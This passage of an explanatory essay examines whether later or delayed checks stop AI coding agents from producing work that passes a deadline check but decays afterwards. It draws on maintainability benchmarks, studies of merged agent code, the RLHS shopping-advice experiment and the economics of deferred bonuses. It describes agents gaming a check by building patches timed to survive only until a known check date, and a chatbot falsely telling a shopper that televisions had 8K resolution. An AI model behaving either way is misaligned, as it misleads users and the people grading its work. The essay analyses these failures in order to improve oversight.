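The agents see no tests and receive no scores. A program passes a checkpoint only if it passes all the hidden tests for the new features and all those from earlier checkpoints. None of the 15 models passed every checkpoint of any problem. GPT-5.5 did best, passing 14.8% of the checkpoints (29 of 196). That figure is low partly because a mistake that isn't fixed also makes the program fail every later checkpoint. GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% when tests from earlier checkpoints weren't counted, and 66.8% when the only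 tests counted were for features that the specification states or shows outright. Across the models, this most lenient rate fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end, while the average cost of a checkpoint rose 2.2 times.

Orlanski and colleagues also measured the code itself in two ways. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already complicated. They first give each function a "mass":

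mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

Complexity here is the number of separate paths through the function, which rises by one with each "if" or loop. Erosion is then

(mass of functions with complexity above 10) / (mass of all functions)

Suppose the retailer's report program has one 36-line function with a complexity of 12 and eight 9-line functions with a complexity of 3 each. The large function has a mass of 72 and the small ones have a combined mass of 72, so erosion is 50%. If an agent adds six new cases and 13 lines to the large function, its mass rises to 126 and erosion rises to 64%. If the agent writes six short new functions instead, erosion falls.

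Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Erosion rose during 77% of the runs and verbosity during 75.5%. In one eight-checkpoint problem, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240. The function handled seven command-line options with seven near-identical pairs of branches, when one shared function would have been enough.

In 473 open-source Python projects, erosion averaged 0.34 and verbosity 0.19, compared with 0.68 and 0.44 in the agents' programs. Erosion also grew about five times as fast per step in the agents' programs. That figure overstates the gap, because each of the agents' steps adds a whole feature to a small new program, while a step in a human project is a commit, a saved set of changes that may barely alter a large program.

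Orlanski and colleagues tried two prompts that asked for better code. The prompts improved the code's initial quality but generally didn't slow its decline. One prompt, which listed wasteful patterns to avoid, cut GPT-5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21. Quality still got worse from checkpoint to checkpoint in every case except GPT-5.4 with this prompt. The two prompts also raised costs by 12% on average, and GPT-5.5 passed only 9.2% of the checkpoints with the prompt that listed wasteful patterns.

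These agents couldn't see any tests, so the decline can't be the result of writing code to fit them. It could still come from a habit learned in training, because a model trained mostly on tasks that end after one attempt has had little reward for writing code that is easy to extend. Limited skill would explain the decline just as well.

The falling pass rates and rising costs may have causes other than the decline in quality. Later checkpoints may be harder, and a longer program takes more reading even if it is well written. Separating these explanations requires giving an agent the same later task with better code to start from.

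### The same task from two starting points

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) reports that comparison. Its benchmark, SWE-Maintain, contains 100 sequences of three real changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. An agent does the second and third tasks in each sequence twice, once starting from the human developers' versions of the earlier changes and once from its own. The agent, the task and the hidden tests stay the same, so any consistent difference between the attempts comes from the starting code.

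Pan and colleagues tested five coding systems, including Claude Code, each with two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which gave 1,996 pairs of attempts. Both attempts at the first task in each sequence start from identical code. Success rates on these first tasks differed by only 1.8 points, which indicates how much difference chance alone makes.

On the later tasks, agents' success rate on the new task was 5.6 points lower when they started from their own code. The loss appeared in all ten combinations of system and model, and it grew from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third. When Pan and colleagues also required every earlier test to pass, the loss was 14.0 points. The table uses this stricter standard and divides the pairs by the state of the agent's own starting code. The differences are calculated from unrounded rates.

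| State of the agent's own starting code | Pairs | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −14.0 |
| Already fails an earlier test | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 |

So 68% of the agents' starting points already failed a test from an earlier task, and agents almost never repaired the fault. Part of the 21.9-point loss comes from the scoring, which penalizes agents for old faults they weren't asked to fix. But old faults also got in the way of new work. When only the new task was scored, agents' success rate was 7.6 points lower starting from this faulty code than from the developers' code.

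One of the projects reads descriptions of changes to files. An agent had to add a function that accepts such a description as text. Its code lost the line endings when it split the text into lines, and failed the hidden tests. The next task was to make another part of the program accept text too. The agent found its own faulty code and reused the method, so the new feature failed in the same way. When the agent started from the developers' code instead, it used their correct method and passed.

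The disadvantage disappeared when the agent's code passed all the earlier tests. Pan and colleagues then removed 28 cases in which the earlier change had already solved the new task or they couldn't check whether it had. In the remaining 619, agents did 2.7 points better on their own code. This could be chance, but the data rule out a loss of more than about half a point. When an agent succeeded from both starting points, it typically processed only about 3% more text on its own code.

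Most of the harm in SWE-Maintain therefore comes from code that was already wrong when the agent handed it over, which a fuller test would have shown. There is little sign of hidden technical debt in code that works.

However, the 14-point loss doesn't measure what happens after a successful check. Agents failed about 57% of the first tasks, and Pan and colleagues carried the failed code forward. In 28% of the cases with an inherited failure, the agent had produced no valid change on the preceding task. A company that ran the same tests on Friday would have rejected the failed code. The loss is more relevant to a company with weak tests, which might accept code that fails the hidden tests.

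Pan and colleagues describe one case that looks like hidden debt. A library that reads timetables for scheduled jobs had to work with Python 3, which no longer recognises the function `xrange`. The developer defined `xrange` once for the whole file, while the agent rewrote only the lines that the task used. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next one. Then code from later in the project's history used `xrange` again, and 8 of 10 tests failed on the agent's version. The case is ambiguous because the developers wrote that later code with their own definition in place. Somebody working from the agent's version might never have used `xrange`.

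### Untidy code and broken code

SlopCodeBench shows agents' code becoming steadily less tidy, while SWE-Maintain suggests that agents' code is as good a foundation as human code once it passes its tests. The two results are compatible, partly because untidiness had little chance to build up in SWE-Maintain. The typical developer's change there was 17 lines long, in a project that people had written, and the agent had made at most two earlier changes. In SlopCodeBench, agents wrote the whole program and extended it up to seven times.

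Orlanski and colleagues measured the structure of the code but didn't test whether that structure caused the later failures. Pan and colleagues looked for such a link by comparing each earlier change with the developers' version on six properties, including size and complexity. None of the six clearly predicted failure on the next task, but the analysis included only 36 cases in which an agent failed when building on its own code and succeeded when building on the developers', so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

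Untidy code may therefore hinder an agent only a little over the next task or two, but more over the next twenty. Neither benchmark tests this directly, because SWE-Maintain is too short and SlopCodeBench has no clean version of the code for comparison.

In *SWE-CI*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) followed agents through longer sequences. Each of their 100 tasks covers part of a real project's history, on average 233 days and 71 commits. In each of up to 20 rounds, one agent turns failing tests into a short list of requirements and another changes the code to meet them. Most of the 20 models avoided regressions throughout a task less than a quarter of the time, and only two, both Claude Opus models, did so more than half the time. Regressions became more frequent in later rounds for 12 of the models. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because agents finish the easy requirements first, so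 the increase doesn't necessarily mean that the code had become harder to change.

On the tasks they solved, 15 of the 20 models followed formatting and naming conventions better than the human developers did, but all 20 wrote code that scored worse on a maintainability index that accounts for complexity. A reviewer who judged the code by neatness would tend to prefer the agents' work. Each company's newer models always scored higher overall than its older ones, so today's models may do better than these results suggest.

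### Projects that adopted Cursor

None of these experiments measures the burden on people. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) comes closer. It studies 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. It compares how these projects changed after adoption with how 1,380 similar projects that didn't adopt Cursor changed over the same period. This method, difference-in-differences, removes trends that affect both groups, but it assumes the groups would have developed alike without Cursor.

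In the first month, the projects added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but this gain was gone after two months. Warnings from automatic code checkers rose by 30% and code complexity by 41%, and both stayed high. In a further analysis, He and colleagues found that increases in warnings and complexity slowed later work. Complexity rose even after they adjusted for the faster pace of development, so having more code doesn't fully explain the increase.

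This is the best evidence that untidy code does harm, and it seems to conflict with SWE-Maintain. But people may struggle with complicated code that agents handle easily, and He and colleagues followed projects for months rather than for two tasks. The gain may also have been short-lived because teams adopted the tool just as they started a burst of work, in which case their output would have risen and then fallen regardless of code quality. The tools have also changed a great deal; Cursor made its agent the default only in February 2025.

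### Bug fixes after a merge

Several research teams have tracked individual pieces of agents' code after a project accepted them. Contributors to open-source projects usually propose changes in a pull request, which the maintainers merge into the project if they approve it. A merge resembles a deadline check, although review can be light and agents often make further changes afterwards.

In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) looked for repairs made within 30 days of a merge. They searched for later pull requests that had a "fix" label and edited one of the same files, then had a language model judge whether each one repaired the earlier change. A person checked a sample of the repairs the model identified, and 90% were genuine. Within the 30 days, 3.68% of agents' merged pull requests needed a repair, compared with 2.34% of those written by people. Within the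 same projects, the odds were 1.62 times as high for agents (margin of error 1.10 to 2.39). Half of the first repairs came within a week.

The check on each repair lowered the share of the agents' pull requests counted as having a follow-up fix within 30 days from 22.9% to 4.5%. Both figures come from a larger group of pull requests than the one used in the comparison with people. Most of the later fixes to the same files therefore didn't repair the change in question, and a study that counts them all as repairs will greatly overstate how often agents' code needs one.

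*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, July 2026) tracked each line of code in 182 projects from its merge until a later commit changed or removed it. The paper reports its results as hazard ratios, which compare how fast two groups of surviving lines are changing at any given time. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and 1.5 means that agents' lines change at one and a half times the rate of human lines.

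The ratio was 1.11 for all changes combined, which is within the range of chance. It was 1.49 for corrective changes, mostly bug fixes, with a margin of error from 1.05 to 2.12. The absolute difference is modest. Within 180 days, corrective changes had altered 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of human lines, a difference of 13 lines per thousand.

Xia and Miller also found that when agents' share of a project's code was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that a commit was a fix were about 8% higher the following month. People's commits showed the same pattern. Agents' code also changed faster, relative to human code, in projects that merged more pull requests without review, with the ratio about 6% higher for every 10 percentage points more merged this way. This fits the idea that weak checks let more faults through, but together, the six project characteristics they examined explained only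 6% of the variation between projects.

### Studies that found no extra burden

Other researchers found that agents' code needed no more attention than human code, or even less. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days. For its size, code from each of the five agents needed no more follow-up commits than human code. Reversals varied more, with projects reversing 11.5% of human pull requests, 6.1% of those by OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% of those by Devin, Cognition's agent. These rates may be too high, because Kraishan identified reversals from the messages on later commits to the most-changed file, and some of those commits may have undone someone else's work.

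Sawada, Shirai and colleagues (2026), in *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, compared 508 files created by agents with 508 created by people in the same 100 projects. Over six months, the agents' files changed less often, and 11.7% of the commits to them were bug fixes, compared with 16.8% for the human files. Sawada and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove the agents' code was better, because developers may avoid files they find hard to understand and some of the files may hardly be used. Code with a silent fault may also go unedited. If nobody notices that the retailer's program skips a shop's sales, its code appears to need no maintenance.

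In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) tracked the lines of code from 2,794 pull requests in 215 projects for at least five months. Agents' code lasted longer than human code when every pull request had equal weight (hazard ratio 0.83), but there was no significant difference when every line had equal weight.

They explain why the weighting matters with an invented project that has 100 human pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines, which somebody reformats a week later. The other 99 add ten lines each, which nobody ever changes. Because of that one reformatting, 91% of the human code has changed when counted by lines, but only 1% when counted by pull requests.

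### Eighty-eight ways to measure survival

In November 2026, the same three researchers published a reanalysis of this data, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026). They ran 88 versions of the survival analysis to see how much the result depends on such choices. The versions differ, for example, in how they follow a line that moves, whether they include code copied from other projects, and whether they count renaming a variable as a change. Some compare agents' code with human code across all the projects, and others compare only code within the same project.

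The researchers separated Devin, which takes on whole tasks by itself, from four agents that people supervise more closely: GitHub Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code. The table shows how many versions gave each result.

| Comparison with human code | Agents' code lasts longer | No clear difference | Agents' code changes sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised agents, all projects | 13 | 9 | 0 |
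| Supervised agents, same projects | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| Devin, all projects | 1 | 18 | 3 |
| Devin, same projects | 0 | 22 | 0 |

These counts account for lines in the same project often changing together. If the researchers treated every line as separate evidence, 15 of the 22 versions in the third row would show Devin's code changing sooner, instead of 3. That would be a serious error because a single pull request contributed 41.7% of Devin's lines, so one decision to reformat that code would count as tens of thousands of separate changes.

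For the supervised agents, the choice of method affects the size of the result but rarely its direction. Their code tends to last longer than human code, mostly because Copilot's does. For Devin, a researcher could get any of the three results, depending on which reasonable-looking method they picked. The 22 results of "no clear difference" within the same projects don't mean that Devin's code lasts as long as human code, because only 31 projects contained both, and the analysis could detect a difference only if one kind of code changed at least three times as fast as the other.

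How long code lasts is a poor measure of its quality, because people also change good code to add features. How many of the changes repair faults matters more, but that count depends on how researchers classify the commits. Rahman and colleagues tested several methods against 618 commits they had labelled by hand, measuring agreement on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Rules that look for keywords such as "fix" scored 0.38, while three language models scored between 0.69 and 0.71. On a smaller sample, agreement between two people was 0.68, so the models did about as well as a second person.

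Keyword rules tend to classify other kinds of work as bug fixes. For example, they classified a commit with the message "fix: update PHP SDK code style to fix failing workflow" as corrective, but the commit restyled the code, and two of the three models classified it as an improvement.

Rahman and colleagues then applied a version of Xia and Miller's method to their own data. When they sorted commits mainly by keywords, the hazard ratio for corrective changes was 0.68, which would mean agents' code needs about a third fewer bug fixes. When they used language models to sort the commits, it was 1.37, or about a third more. Neither result was statistically significant.

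This weakens Xia and Miller's finding but doesn't overturn it. Their classifier used a language model for unclear cases and agreed with human labels at 0.94 on a sample of 100 commits, so it was probably much better than the keyword rules in the reanalysis. The more reliable method's ratio of 1.37 is also close to their 1.49, and Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' count of verified repairs also supports their finding. However, Rahman and colleagues found that, after correcting for the models' errors, about one in four later changes was a bug fix whether people or agents had written the code. Agents' code most likely needs somewhat more repair than human code, though the difference may be small and probably varies by agent.

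### Who does the repairs

People made 87.7% of the later commits that changed agents' code in Rahman and colleagues' data and 83% in Sawada and colleagues' sample. Yet Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the agent that wrote the faulty code also submitted 69.6% of the verified repairs. These findings mostly describe different work, because repairs within 30 days are a small part of all later changes to the code, and agents do a larger share of the early work than of the later work. Half of Devin's changes to its own code came within 2.8 days of the merge. Of the 20 that the researchers examined, 14 continued the original work or moved on to the next item in the same series.

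Even when an agent repairs the code, people may have to spend time noticing the fault, asking for the fix and reviewing it. These studies count commits and pull requests, not hours, so they can't show whether agents save more time by writing code than people later spend on it. They also leave out anyone who relied on a wrong result, like the retailer's buyer who ordered too little stock.

None of the studies randomly assigned agents to different ways of grading. In the open-source projects, people chose which agent to use and what to give it. If they gave agents simpler, better-defined tasks, agents' code would need less repair for that reason alone. Some of the "human" code probably came from AI tools too, which would hide part of any difference between the two. The benchmarks control the tasks, but their designers grade every agent the same way. Extra faults in agents' code could therefore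 come from limited skill, the choice of tasks, careless review, or training that rewarded passing a single check.

To isolate the effect of a deadline check, researchers could give two groups of agents the same tasks, grading one group only at the deadline and the other on later results as well. They would then have the same people or agents extend both sets of code. *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (Coppola, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned study, not yet reported, that will have agents redo old bug fixes and compare the resulting technical debt with that of the human versions. The study will hold the tasks constant but won't vary the grading.

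## Does checking later remove the incentive?

Checking later reduces the incentive to do fragile work. But much of the incentive remains if the agent knows the date, because it can build something that lasts only until the check. A delayed check works best against failures that the agent can't time and that become visible before the check. The most direct experiment trained small chatbots to give shopping advice, so the case for delayed checks on code still rests largely on arithmetic and on economists' work on deferred pay.

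### The same patch, checked later

In the earlier example, the agent preferred the patch because it scored 91 on Friday and the durable fix scored only 74. Suppose the retailer now pays the 100 points only if the report passes on Friday and still works w weeks later. Each method then scores

B·p·(1 − f)ʷ − k·h

The weekly failure rate, f, now affects the agent's score. It is 0.5% for the fix and 10% for the patch, so delaying the check lowers the score for the patch far more than for the fix.

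| Weeks until the check | Durable fix | Patch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.0 | 91.0 |
| 1 | 73.6 | 81.5 |
| 2 | 73.1 | 73.0 |
| 4 | 72.2 | 58.3 |
| 8 | 70.5 | 36.9 |
| 26 | 63.0 | 2.1 |

The patch is still ahead at one week, the two methods are almost level at two, and the fix is well ahead at four. The retailer needs the report for 26 weeks but doesn't have to wait that long to change the agent's choice.

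These scores assume that the agent doesn't mind waiting. If it values a reward 10% less for each week of delay, the patch still scores higher than the fix at two weeks (58.3 to 56.2), but the fix scores higher at three (48.6 to 46.5). At twenty weeks the fix scores −6.1 and the patch −2.6, so the agent does better by doing nothing, which scores zero. The retailer could offset the discount with a larger reward, but it would have to offer about 152 points at four weeks, or about 820 at twenty, to motivate the agent as much as 100 points would without the discount.

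Checking later also doesn't help if the later check can't detect the fault. If the manager only confirms again in a month that the report arrived, the version that leaves out a shop passes again. Waiting exposes the omission only if somebody uses the figures in the meantime, notices the missing shop and tells the grader.

### A patch built to last four weeks

The patch's failure rate is fixed in the table, but an agent that knows the date of the check can make a patch that lasts until then. For example, four hours of work instead of two might produce a patch that is certain to last through week 4. The effort subtracts 8 points, so the patch scores 95 − 8 = 87 when checked in week 4, while the fix scores 72.2. In the temporary database key example, the agent could ask for a key that expires the day after the check.

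This can leave the retailer worse off than having no later check. If the new patch breaks right after week 4, it is worth an average of 38 points to the retailer. The ordinary patch, which the agent would have chosen under Friday's check alone, is worth about 80, and the fix about 219.

The agent doesn't have to plan any of this. If every check in training comes after four weeks, training strengthens whatever habits produce code that works for four weeks.

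The severity of the problem depends on how much the agent controls when its work fails. It can choose when a key expires, but not when the till supplier will redesign its files. A patch that must last a long time may also take as much work as a proper repair. And if the retailer plans to retire the report after a month, a four-week patch is enough. But when the work should outlast the check, checking at a later date that the agent knows only moves the deadline. A different remedy is to keep the date unpredictable.

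### Advice judged after the purchase

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether later feedback changes what a model learns. Developers often train chatbots on people's judgements of their answers, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Liang and colleagues argue that people who judge advice immediately are judging the outcome they expect, and that the chatbot can inflate this expectation. So they compared judgements made at the end of a conversation with judgements made after the user had learned the outcome.

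In the main task, a shopper needs a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and has three products to choose from, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot sees all the details, but the shopper has to ask for them. The shopper then buys one product or none. Buying nothing gives a utility of 0, and buying a product without the required feature gives −1. Buying a suitable product gives a utility equal to the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so a shopper who pays $1,500 when the cheapest suitable product costs $1,000 gets 0.67. Two other tasks used the same design for restaurants and online courses.

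The researchers simulated purchases rather than waiting for real ones. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the shoppers, simulated the outcome of each decision and judged the advice. It supplied 10,000 training comparisons for each task. The table shows the shopping task results for a small chatbot, Llama-2-7B, under one of the training methods.

| | Judged at the end of the conversation | Judged after the simulated outcome |
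|---|---|---|
| Shopper's rating, from −1 to 1 | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| Shopper's utility | −0.71 | 0.18 |

Shoppers gave almost perfect ratings to a chatbot trained on immediate feedback, even though they would have done better to buy nothing. In one conversation, it claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution, when none did. A chatbot trained on later feedback told the shopper that none had it.

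Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of a slightly newer model, Llama-3-8B, on 200 people. Immediately after the conversation, people rated the two almost equally, giving 3.74 out of 5 to the version trained on immediate feedback and 3.69 to the other. Once they knew whether the product met their needs, the first version's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71. Average utility was −0.16 for the first version and 0.43 for the second. The regret rate, measured by whether buyers returned the product, was 64% for the first and 23% for the second.

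The paper also includes a theorem on how much later information an evaluator needs. If the evaluator sees N steps beyond the conversation, the estimated difference in value between two ways of behaving can be wrong by at most

γᴺ⁺¹·(r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

Here r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards possible in one step, and γ is the user's discount factor. The theorem assumes an evaluator who usually picks the better outcome, and does so more reliably when the difference between the outcomes is larger. As N grows, this evaluator's choices come as close as desired to those of someone who sees the whole future.

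Suppose each of the retailer's weekly reports is worth between 0 and 10 points, and each week counts 10% less than the one before. All the weeks together are then worth at most 100 points. The error can be as large as 90 points with no later information, 59 with four weeks of it and 5.8 with 26. A four-week check misses the damage from the patch that fails after week 4. The error shrinks only because distant weeks count for less. If each week counts only 1% less than the one before, the maximum total is 1,000 points, and four weeks of later information can still leave an error of 951.

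*RLHS* is good evidence that training on outcomes can produce more honest advice than training on first impressions. It is weaker evidence about durable work. The television already lacked 8K resolution when the chatbot recommended it, so the shopper faced a coverage gap and could have found the problem by quickly checking the specifications. No chatbot gave advice that was sound at first but failed later, and none could control when the user would discover a problem.

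The simulation may not carry over to code either. Liang and colleagues note that the simulated outcome depends on the product, not on the chatbot's claims about it, so the chatbot gains nothing by distorting the simulation. The results held even when the small chatbot's own model simulated the outcomes, with an average utility of 0.12. But a simulator can't predict what a program will do in March without running or reading it, and the agent that wrote the program would then gain from any fault the simulator overlooked. The chatbots were also small, and each shopper made one decision, whereas software involves decisions by many people. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of cause and effect will need more elaborate simulations.

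### The best date for a bonus

In *Only Time Will Tell* (2019), the economists Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp work out how long an employer should wait before paying for work whose quality becomes clear slowly. In their model, an employee makes one hidden choice, such as whether to screen a loan carefully, and evidence about the choice accumulates over time. The employee is less patient than the employer, so a later bonus has to be bigger.

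When the evidence consists of whether something has failed yet, its strength at time t is

I(t) = 1 − S_L(t)/S_H(t)

S_L and S_H are the chances that the work has survived until t after a careless and a careful choice, respectively. I(t) starts at 0 and can only rise. If the employee has no attractive alternative job, the cheapest date for the bonus is the one that maximises

e^(−Δr·t)·I(t)

where Δr is the difference between the two discount rates. The employer should keep waiting as long as the evidence improves faster, in percentage terms, than the cost of waiting grows.

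The retailer can use the same reasoning to find the best date for the check. Suppose again that the agent discounts rewards by 10% a week, that the retailer doesn't discount them, and that the agent can't choose when the patch fails. The reward has to make the fix better for the agent than either the patch or doing nothing.

| Week of the check | Smallest reward that makes the agent choose the fix | Average payment |
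|---|---|---|
| 2 | 122 | 109 |
| 4 | 71 | 62 |
| 7 | 61 | 53 |
| 12 | 73 | 62 |
| 20 | 162 | 132 |

Week 7 is the cheapest time to check. Before then, too many patches still work, and afterwards the agent needs too much compensation for the wait. If the discount were only 1% a week, the cheapest time would be week 15.

The model also implies that an employer should pay employees with good alternatives sooner, because it has to offer them a generous package anyway and can motivate them with weaker evidence. If employees also dislike risk, the employer should spread the bonus over more dates and demand a better record at each one.

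Early failure can even be a sign of far-sighted work. In one of the paper's examples, a short-sighted choice succeeds half the time in every period. With the paper's illustrative values, a far-sighted choice succeeds one time in three in the first period and five times in nine in the second. The best evidence of far-sighted work is therefore a failure followed by a success. A bonus for succeeding in the first period would reward the short-sighted choice. The retailer has a milder version of this problem, since the patch is slightly more likely than the fix to pass on Friday.

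### When a rule forces the delay

After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators began requiring banks to pay bonuses later. In Britain, banks must defer some bonuses for three to seven years and can reclaim them for seven to ten, according to *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2021). Keeping bankers' money at risk for longer may not make them take more care, because the bank still decides how much care to pay for and can redesign the rest of the contract.

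Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2015), in *Regulating Deferred Incentive Pay*, show how this can reduce care. Their employee has to win business, which the bank sees at once, and also has to vet it, which the bank can judge only by waiting to see whether anything goes wrong. Call the level of care μ, the chance that a deal is of the safer kind. If a single bonus after a delay of T provides the incentive, its average cost to the bank is

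c′(μ)·e^(Δr·T)·[μ + 1/(e^(Δλ·T) − 1)]

Here c′(μ) is the employee's cost of taking slightly more care, and Δλ is the difference between the failure rates of risky and safe deals. A longer delay shrinks the last fraction, because the evidence improves, but it raises the factor e^(Δr·T), which compensates the employee for waiting. Left alone, the bank picks the delay that balances these two effects.

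A rule that pushes the delay beyond that point makes extra care more expensive for the bank. Employees who take more care collect the bonus more often, and each bonus now includes a larger premium for the wait, so the bank asks for less care.

The effect reverses when winning business is hard. The bank would then prefer to pay part of the bonus immediately, however the deal turns out. The rule delays that part too, so the bank makes it depend on results, and care increases. When little incentive is needed to win business, care in the model is highest without a rule.

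The authors' 2021 article, which uses a different model, concludes that strict rules on delaying bonuses always backfire, and that moderate ones reliably reduce risk only if the employees have lucrative alternatives. In the 2015 model, by contrast, a long enough delay can force the bank to pay for more care, because only a large bonus will still persuade employees to win business. Despite this disagreement, the broader point still holds that if a bank wants its staff to take risks, changing the date of the bonus won't change that. The authors therefore recommend making shareholders put up more of the bank's money.

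The company that trains a coding agent is the closest match to the bank. If customers agreed to pay only for code that survived three months, the company could train for durability, or raise its prices and accept more failures. The finding that a later date can backfire depends on this conflict between the party that sets the date and the party that designs the reward, so it doesn't apply to a retailer that does both and bears the losses from failure itself.

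### Teachers judged by the next course

A later check is worth the effort only if it rewards different work from an early one. In *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, Carrell and West (2010) looked for such a difference among 10,534 students who attended the US Air Force Academy between 2000 and 2007. The academy assigned students to professors at random, and everyone taking introductory calculus followed the same syllabus and sat the same exam. The professors marked it together, each taking one question for all the students, so a lenient marker couldn't favour a particular class.

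Even students specialising in the humanities then had to take courses that relied on calculus, including physics, statistics and several kinds of engineering. Carrell and West could therefore measure each calculus professor's effect on both the students' calculus results and their later results.

Having a professor one standard deviation better than average raised a student's calculus results by only about 0.05 standard deviations, and the effect on later courses was about the same size. But professors who ranked high on one measure tended to rank low on the other (rank correlation −0.68). The professor who ranked last for later results ranked seventh for calculus results and sixth in student evaluations.

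Associate and full professors, who were more experienced than lecturers, scored 0.69 standard deviations lower than them on the calculus measure but 0.70 higher on the later one. Students' evaluations correlated positively with calculus results (rank correlation 0.36) and negatively with later results (−0.31).

Carrell and West write in their summary that professors who excel at raising current results harm later ones, but their main estimate doesn't support so strong a claim. They put the covariance between professors' effects on current and later results at −0.0004, with a margin of error from −0.0051 to 0.0043. That corresponds to a correlation of only about −0.15, and the data are also consistent with a positive one. The figure of −0.68 comes from ranking individual professors by statistical estimates of their effects, which makes the relationship look firmer than it is. It is safer to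 conclude that good calculus results were weak evidence of how well a professor had prepared students for later courses.

All the professors had a copy of the exam in advance, much as a coding agent has its visible tests. Carrell and West suggest that less experienced professors may have kept closer to the tested material while more experienced ones taught more broadly, but they call this speculation. The study shows that a later check would favour different professors. It didn't change what anyone was rewarded for, so it leaves open whether professors would teach differently if they expected a later check.

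Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari (2014) found a similar result in *Evaluating students' evaluations of professors*, which also used random assignment. They measured teachers at Bocconi University in Italy by their students' performance in later courses, and found that the more effective teachers received worse evaluations. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported a gap of about 43% of a standard deviation between students of the best and the worst teachers.

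Even later courses may not capture what students ultimately want. In *The Academic and Labor Market Returns of University Professors*, the same three researchers linked the university's records to Italian tax data and found that a teacher's effect on students' grades was only mildly related to the effect on their earnings. Similarly, a check after four weeks might favour better repairs than Friday's check does, but still miss much of what determines whether the report works after a year.

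### What waiting costs a developer

An employee may discount a later bonus because the rent is due this month, but developers choose how much a model discounts later rewards in training. The discount factor, γ, usually applies to each step the agent takes, not to each calendar week. Developers can set γ to 1, or attach the result from week 4 to the finished attempt, so that the delay doesn't reduce the value of the reward.

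Waiting for later results does slow developers down. If every round of training needed four-week results from the round before, they could fit in only 13 rounds a year. They could start new rounds without waiting, but the results would then describe an older version of the model. *The Verification Horizon* reports that developers already handle feedback from users of coding agents this way, mostly extracting it from old records and using it in later rounds of training. The paper calls for methods that learn from it sooner.

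Quick judgements are also much easier to collect. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) warns that a judgement made during a conversation can mislead when the consequences come later. According to *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026), one reason developers still rely on such judgements is that they rarely measure longer-term outcomes, which are hard to turn into the frequent signals that training needs.

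Replaying recorded events can shorten the wait for results. *ReLiveGym* (2026) replays weeks of past events to agents, one simulated day at a time, and tells them how their earlier commitments turned out. In one version, the agent gets a daily note listing those outcomes and statistics such as its number of false alarms. In another, three agents start together, and only the commitments of the best performer so far count. A retailer could run six months of old sales files through a newly repaired program in an afternoon. That would show whether the program can read those files, but not whether it can handle changes a supplier makes next year.

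### Who broke the report?

A longer wait gives other people more chances to break the work. Suppose that each week somebody else's mistake breaks one in ten working reports, whichever method the agent used, and the agent loses its reward. Every expected reward then shrinks by 10% a week, just as it did for the impatient agent. The patch has the higher expected payoff until week 2, the fix does from week 3, and by week 20 neither is worth doing. A perfectly patient agent can therefore behave like an impatient one if it often loses rewards for reasons it can't control.

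These accidents also make the results harder to learn from. Suppose a developer wants the measured difference between the fix and the patch to be at least twice its standard error, a common threshold. With a check at week 8, that takes about 13 attempts with each method if there are no outside mistakes, and about 260 if there are. Carrell and West faced similar noise. In the later courses, shocks that affected a whole calculus class had about ten times the variance of the professors' own effects, so each professor would have to teach about ten classes for the average shock to vary only as much as those effects. The professors in their data taught fewer than seven on average.

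Excusing the agent whenever someone else's change breaks its work can bring the original incentive back. The patch in the example breaks because the till supplier changes its file layout. If the grader blames the supplier each time, the agent keeps its reward and has no reason to write anything sturdier. The grader needs to check whether a sound repair would have survived the same change.

*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) makes a similar comparison to Pan and colleagues', setting the same later task on an agent's code and on a human's. If the task fails only on the agent's version, the agent's earlier work is the likely cause. The clearest predictors of such failures were subtle differences in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors. Complexity and wordiness, the usual signs of poor code, didn't fully explain the failures.

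A comparison like this needs a second, sound version of the work, which a company seldom has. Pan and colleagues recommend an easier method: keep the tests from earlier tasks and run them after every change. A regression then shows up at the change that caused it, while the repair is still small. This identifies the responsible change only if a test for the broken behaviour already exists, and none did in their timetable library case.

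Even when the agent is clearly at fault, the developer has to work out which of its many actions to discourage. *RELACE* (2026) does this by adding the final outcome of a finished attempt to what the model knew at each step, then measuring how much this changes the probability the model gives to the action it took. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) also uses known outcomes, comparing the model's choices with those favoured in hindsight, and reports more stable and efficient training on long tasks. Both methods start from an outcome that follows directly from the agent's actions. If a supplier, two programmers and another agent have all changed the system over a month, the developer would first have to separate their effects from the agent's.

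## Do repeated or unannounced checks remove the incentive?

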